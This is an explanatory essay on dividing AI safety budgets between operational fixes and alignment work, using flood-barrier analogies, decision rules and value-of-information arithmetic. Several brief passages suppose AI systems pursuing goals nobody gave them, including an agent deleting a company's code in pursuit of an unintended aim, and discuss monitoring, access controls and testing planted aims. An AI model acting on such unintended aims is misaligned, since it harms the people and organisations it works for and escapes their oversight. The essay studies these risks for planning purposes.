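It may have to do so sooner than planned. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than expected. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, says senior Agency officials told ministers this, and the IET, an engineering institution, puts the cost at £20 billion or more. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), citing the Financial Times story, says closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If so, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the new deadline for raising the upstream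 walls.

The timetable allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in use. At that pace, a barrier needed by 2060 would have to be chosen by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have had to be chosen by 2020. Faster construction could shorten the wait, but London's existing barrier began operating 29 years after the 1953 flood, which also struck England.

### Frequent river floods and rare tidal floods

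The barrier also reduces river flooding in west London, a smaller and more frequent problem. After heavy rain, the Agency can close it at low tide to keep the sea out and leave more room for river water. In the wet winter of 2013–14, 41 of the 50 closures were for river floods.

In flood protection, the closest match to the decision about how to divide AI safety effort is the decision about when to close the Thames Barrier. The Environment Agency can close the barrier only a limited number of times, and each closure for a river flood wears the gates and takes time from maintenance. The Agency plans to phase out these closures by 2035 so that the barrier stays reliable for tidal floods. It also says it will stop using the barrier for smaller river floods.

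The main argument for this choice is that central London has no substitute for the barrier during a large surge, whereas west London could have other protection against river floods. This argument does not require an exact probability of a tidal disaster. A laboratory could use the same reasoning when assigning staff. If only a few researchers can examine an unreleased model for dangerous aims, and many engineers can fix product faults, the laboratory has a reason to keep those researchers on alignment work.

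However, the argument only works if someone provides the alternative protection. If nobody does, people in west London will have more floods in exchange for a more reliable barrier that may not face an extreme surge for decades. The Agency can also reduce closures without taking protection away from anyone by forecasting tides more accurately, since it sometimes closes the gates as a precaution when it is unsure how high a tide will be. A laboratory might similarly free up researchers' time by automating routine checks.

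### Where the match with AI fails

Flood planners can use tide-gauge records, but nobody has comparable measurements for *p*. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, but has risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. These records leave doubt about extreme storms, as Oddo and colleagues found, but they give planners a rate to start from and a way to notice when it changes.

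Planners also know how their spending leads to protection. A sound wall holds back water up to its own height, and engineers can inspect it. Without this knowledge, van Dantzig's formula would be far less reliable. If *a* were 1.3 instead of 2.6, so that each metre of height reduced the risk less, the best heightening would rise from 2.1 to 3.7 metres. Halving *a* therefore changes the answer more than a tenfold error in *p*₀. If extra height barely reduced the risk, the best heightening would be zero. The effect of alignment work is unknown, so using the dike formula without a good estimate of it would give a precise but unreliable budget.

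Finally, sea level changes slowly. Van Dantzig estimated that a rise of about 23 cm at Hook of Holland doubles the chance that the sea will overtop a dike. At the Thames's recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, that rise would take about 63 years, and the chance would grow by less than 6% between five-yearly reviews. If the danger from AI doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold between such reviews. Ice sheets could speed up the sea's rise, but planners would probably still have years to see this on their gauges, while an AI developer might have only the months between one model and the next.

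## Choosing a rule, setting the split and reviewing it

The rules applied to the running example don't all select the same plan for the $100 million.

| Rule | Choice | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss at the best estimate | Plan B | *p* is 0.1%. Below 0.075% the choice is Plan A, and above 0.24% it is Plan C. |
| Lowest expected loss on average | Plan C | Estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% get equal weight. With only 10% on the highest and the rest shared equally, the choice is Plan B. |
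| Smallest worst-case expected loss | Plan C | Alignment work is sure to have its full effect. If it might have none, the choice is Plan A. |
| Info-gap robustness | Plan B or C | The choice is Plan B if the loss limit is below $2,380 million and Plan C if it is above. |
| Minimax regret | Plan C | *p* multiplied by the effect of alignment work could be as high as 2%. If it could not exceed 0.5%, the choice would be Plan B. |
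| Most futures with acceptable regret | Plan B | The limit on regret is $75 million. At $50 million the choice is Plan A, and at $180 million it is Plan C. |

Plan C ranks first on the average, the worst case and minimax regret for much the same reason. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss from catastrophe is about $10 billion a year, which dominates the average and also produces the worst case and the largest regrets. The three results are therefore not independent evidence for Plan C.

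The rules that select Plan B give the 1% figure less influence. Using only the best estimate leaves it out. An info-gap analysis with a limit of $1,500 million doesn't consider values above 0.142%, the point at which Plan B fails. Counting futures gives a future in which Plan B's regret is $880 million no more weight than one in which it is $130 million.

The first two rows of the table use the same rule with different inputs. The best estimate is a safe input only when the other plausible values would lead to the same plan.

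Plan A is the better choice mainly when *p* is very low or alignment work may not succeed. At *p* = 0.1%, Plan A beats Plan B if alignment work achieves less than 75% of the assumed cuts. A manager who prefers Plan A and one who prefers Plan C may therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Some people would reject all six rules because they think one kind of harm should get priority for funding. At *p* = 0.1%, moving from Plan A to Plan B lets through another 300 operational incidents a year and adds a 1 in 12,500 annual chance of preventing a catastrophe. Over a century, the organisation would let through 30,000 more incidents and have a less than 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

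Those incidents happen to identifiable people, and the company that built the product often caused the harm. Most people think a company owes more to its own victims than to strangers it might one day help. Operational work is also easier to hold to account, because managers can check whether a fix reduced incidents, while an alignment programme could fail for ten years without anybody noticing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took this side and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

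People who give priority to catastrophes point to their scale and irreversibility. A company can compensate a customer for a bad answer, but human extinction would leave no one to compensate. Many of the people a catastrophe would kill are alive now, so the dispute isn't simply between present and future generations.

They also argue that alignment work is neglected, since customers already push companies to fix product faults. Suppose laboratories have spent their money as in Plan A and a foundation adds $40 million. At *p* = 0.1%, the foundation would prevent $80 million of expected loss through alignment work, but no more than $60 million through operational work, because the cheapest fixes are already in place. If the laboratories had followed Plan C instead, the foundation would do better to fund operational work, which would prevent $120 million of expected loss. A funder therefore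 needs to know what others are funding before relying on the neglect argument.

The duty to identifiable victims is stronger for a laboratory, which causes some of the harm, than for a foundation, which causes none. This duty supports a minimum level of protection better than it supports spending every remaining dollar on operational work, because each additional dollar prevents less harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against drawing a sharp line between work on well-measured harms and work on catastrophic risks. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophes. Some of these harms have a common cause. Language models, for example, produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in the text they learned from. Other catastrophic risks,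 such as AI undermining democracy until people permanently lose political power, are larger versions of harms that researchers already study.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that laboratories shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider work that makes no claim about catastrophes. They respond to the worry that this would leave too little money for catastrophic risk by saying that work on catastrophic risk would still get priority if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect that it would not. Their proposal would prevent a funder from rejecting a project because of its label, but the funder would still need a way to compare a measured reduction in harm with a very uncertain one. The rules in the table differ on how to make that comparison.

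### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. For each supposed effect, such as more hype and investment, a critic would have to show that it is real, that talk of extinction caused it and that it draws attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention in this way.

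In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

The stories about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, those ratings rose by 0.11 points, a difference that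 could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but it covers only attitudes measured in a survey. People can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, but money spent on one usually isn't available for the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, treats the study as settling the matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still unresolved.

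### Minimum protection and work that reduces both harms

A practical way to set the split is to first fund the protection that law and basic duties require whatever *p* is. Suppose these require a company to keep operational losses to at most $300 million a year. In the running example, that takes about $23 million of operational work, which rules out Plan C and leaves up to $77 million for alignment. With *p* at the 0.37% average, spending all $77 million on alignment gives an expected loss of about $3,507 million. The required minimum therefore makes the expected loss $22 million higher than under Plan C, but it is still $43 million lower than under Plan B.

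Meeting a limit of $160 million would instead take $90 million and leave only Plan A. Whoever sets the minimum can therefore determine the whole split, so the company should base that minimum on legal duties and on harms it would refuse to impose even if catastrophe were impossible. It should consider ordinary product improvements in the later comparison.

The next candidates are projects that reduce both kinds of harm. The same permission checks may apply to an AI agent that would delete a company's code by mistake and to one that would do so in pursuit of an unintended aim. Suppose spending $10 million on better monitoring and access controls would cut operational losses by 3% and *p* by 1%. The table compares this with other ways to spend $10 million on top of Plan B.

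| Expected loss prevented ($ million) | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More operational work | **15** | 15 | 15 |
| More alignment work | 1.25 | 12.5 | **125** |
| Monitoring and access controls | 13 | **22** | 112 |

The controls are always close to the best use, and they would still save $12 million if they did nothing about *p*. But if they did each job half as well, they would save only $11 million at *p* = 0.1%, less than either specialised use, so describing two benefits isn't enough to justify funding a project.

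In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand AI incidents and recover from them. In mild futures it protects profits, and in severe ones it may determine whether an organisation or even a state survives. Jackson expects frequent accidents because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. Resilience would be valuable in that world, but it helps only if people can still recover, so it can't replace work to prevent the worst outcomes.

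### Dividing the rest by a stated rule

The organisation can divide the remaining money by any of the rules in the first table, but it should choose the rule, the range for *p* and any limits before seeing which plan they lead to. If it can defend rough weights for different values of *p*, minimising average expected loss is the simplest choice. Otherwise, it needs a rule that makes explicit how cautious the organisation wants to be.

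Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends Hurwicz's weighted rule as one tool for government agencies. Officials would have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how much weight to give each. Farber likes the rule because politicians and the public can understand it, and because it leaves the value judgement to officials instead of hiding it in a technical model.

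Farber also describes a version that includes the better-understood middle of the range. In the running example, putting 10% of the weight on each end of the range for *p* and 80% on the best estimate is equivalent to setting *p* at about 0.18%, which selects Plan B. Farber does not think any one approach is best in every situation, and asks agencies to explain which method they used and why.

Official guidance in the United States is less specific. Agencies analyse major rules under Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025. Under the circular, when scientists can't estimate the odds, agencies may present several plausible scenarios, with any information that might show which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change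 the conclusion, agencies should consider more research before making a rule.

Farber complains that the circular doesn't explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. The advice on research also fits AI awkwardly. It makes sense when the main danger is committing to an expensive rule too early, but for an alignment catastrophe it faces the evidence dilemma.

Under the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, officials should record important effects that they cannot express in money. They should also calculate *switching values*, the break-even points for any uncertain figure. The switching values for *p* are 0.075% and 0.24%. A laboratory could publish them without claiming to know *p*, and readers could then see which estimates of the danger would justify its budget.

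### What evidence is worth

Part of the budget should pay for evidence that could change the split. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Without more information, Plan C has the lowest average expected loss, at $3,485 million. If the decision-maker could learn the true value first, they would choose Plan A at 0.01%, saving $167 million compared with Plan C, and Plan B at 0.1%, saving $70 million. At 1% they would keep Plan C and save nothing. The average saving is

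(167 + 70 + 0) ÷ 3 = $79 million

This is the most that any study of *p* could be worth for a single year's budget, and the decision-maker would learn much less from a real one. For example, a test might give an alarm 80% of the time if *p* is 1%, and no alarm 80% of the time if *p* is lower. If there is no alarm, the average for *p* falls from 0.37% to 0.16%, so the decision-maker switches to Plan B and saves $40 million. This happens 60% of the time, so the test is worth $24 million. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the decision-maker would choose Plan C whatever the result.

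Each dollar taken from Plan C's alignment work to pay for the test gives up about $4.60 of expected savings. The test is worth $24 million, so the decision-maker should spend no more than roughly $5 million of the safety budget on it.

Evidence about whether alignment work succeeds can be almost as valuable as evidence about *p*. Suppose the three values of *p* are still equally likely, and the work is equally likely to have its full effect or none. Plan B is then the best choice without more information. Learning the true *p* would be worth about $69 million, and learning whether the work succeeds would be worth about $63 million. Whether the work succeeds is easier to study, because researchers can test their methods on aims they planted in a model. However, success with a planted aim doesn't guarantee success with one that arose by itself.

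A regulator or funder can also pay other people to look for problems. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards as among the least. They were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and they answered in early 2025, before the AI agent incidents of 2026. Their support for disclosure still fits the calculation above, since a company's own test results may be the cheapest evidence available.

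### Reviews, triggers and dissent

An organisation that starts with Plan B can set its triggers at the points where another plan becomes better. Each row in this table assumes that the other figures stay the same.

| Signpost | Starting value | Trigger | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational loss without safety work, corrected for unreported incidents | $400 million | Above $533 million | Plan A |
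| Effect of alignment work, as a share of the assumed cuts | 100% | Below 75% | Plan A |
| Estimate of *p* | 0.1% | Below 0.075% | Plan A |
| Estimate of *p* | 0.1% | Above 0.24% | Plan C |

Small changes can also add up. If the operational loss rose to $480 million and alignment work achieved 85% of the assumed cuts, Plan A would be slightly better than Plan B, even though neither figure would have reached its trigger. Reviewers should therefore recalculate the whole comparison at every review, and a laboratory should do this both on fixed dates and before releasing a much more capable model.

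A review is more useful if people can see why the organisation made its original choice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written record for decisions about deploying AI systems. In it, the decision-maker explains how they framed the decision and why, which simplifications they consider accurate enough, what they do not understand, and whether those gaps matter. Barrett and colleagues found that they could apply the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they haven't yet used their proposed tests to check what real decision-makers understand.

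A budget committee could record the strongest objection to its choice and the evidence that would show the objection was right. For Plan B, a dissenting member might write that alignment work will achieve less than half of the assumed cuts, and name an experiment that would show this within a year. At the next review, the committee could check whether the dissenter was right instead of repeating the argument. Outside reviewers can also dissent, as METR did when it examined Anthropic's risk report.

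### How laboratories and funders divide their money

No leading laboratory appears to publish how it divides safety spending between operational and alignment work. Even a willing company would find the figures hard to produce, because the same monitoring team may catch both ordinary faults and signs of unintended aims. Company accounts that separate research from the cost of serving customers don't show this split, since each category can include both kinds of safety work.

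More is known about funders. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Because so few people make these decisions, a mistake shared by several of them could affect much of the field.

Several of these funders concentrate on alignment. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* justifies its funding by the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* focuses more narrowly on projects that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes "hits-based giving", in which it accepts a high chance that a project will fail if success could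 be very valuable. It also considers what additional money would achieve, not only how cost-effective the existing work is.

A specialised funder doesn't need to divide its own money evenly. If companies and governments already pay for operational work, putting every grant into alignment may improve the overall split. But without figures from the laboratories, the funder can't tell how much of this alignment work companies would have done anyway.

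### Common errors and their signs

One common error is to treat an unquantified harm as zero. If the decision-maker leaves catastrophe out of the running example because *p* is too uncertain, Plan A appears better by $60 million. The sign of this error is a total that includes only the measured items, with the largest risk in a note underneath.

A dispute over American air pollution rules shows how this can happen even with fairly good evidence. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, while still calculating what rules cost companies. The agency said its earlier figures gave a false sense of precision, and a spokesperson told Axios that it would still consider the effects on health (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick reply in *How the US Environmental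 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) that the EPA had reported ranges and probability distributions for decades. In 2024 it estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. They also note that the new analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty in costs. If the EPA is worried about false precision, it should apply the same standard to costs as to benefits.

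Another error is to fund whatever is easy to count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers can do and assess technical work more easily on systems that already exist. This is an advantage, but it can lead managers to choose projects for their measurable results without asking how much harm those projects prevent. One sign of this is that every team's target is a number of closed incidents or a benchmark score. Another is that alignment researchers keep moving to product work because it gives them something to report each quarter.

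Analysts can also choose the range for *p* to fit the conclusion they want. Under the worst-case rule, lowering the top of the range from 0.3% to 0.2% moves $40 million out of alignment work. Readers should be suspicious of a range that stops just short of a break-even probability, or that changed after the first results. The organisation can reduce the temptation by having people outside the budget process set the range, and by also publishing the results for a wider range.

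The last error is to set triggers that nobody monitors. The warning signs are a trigger with no named person responsible for it, no date for the next measurement and no money set aside for the change it is supposed to start. A test score may also come from a model the company has since replaced. A board can check by asking what the latest value of each signpost is, who measured it and on which model.
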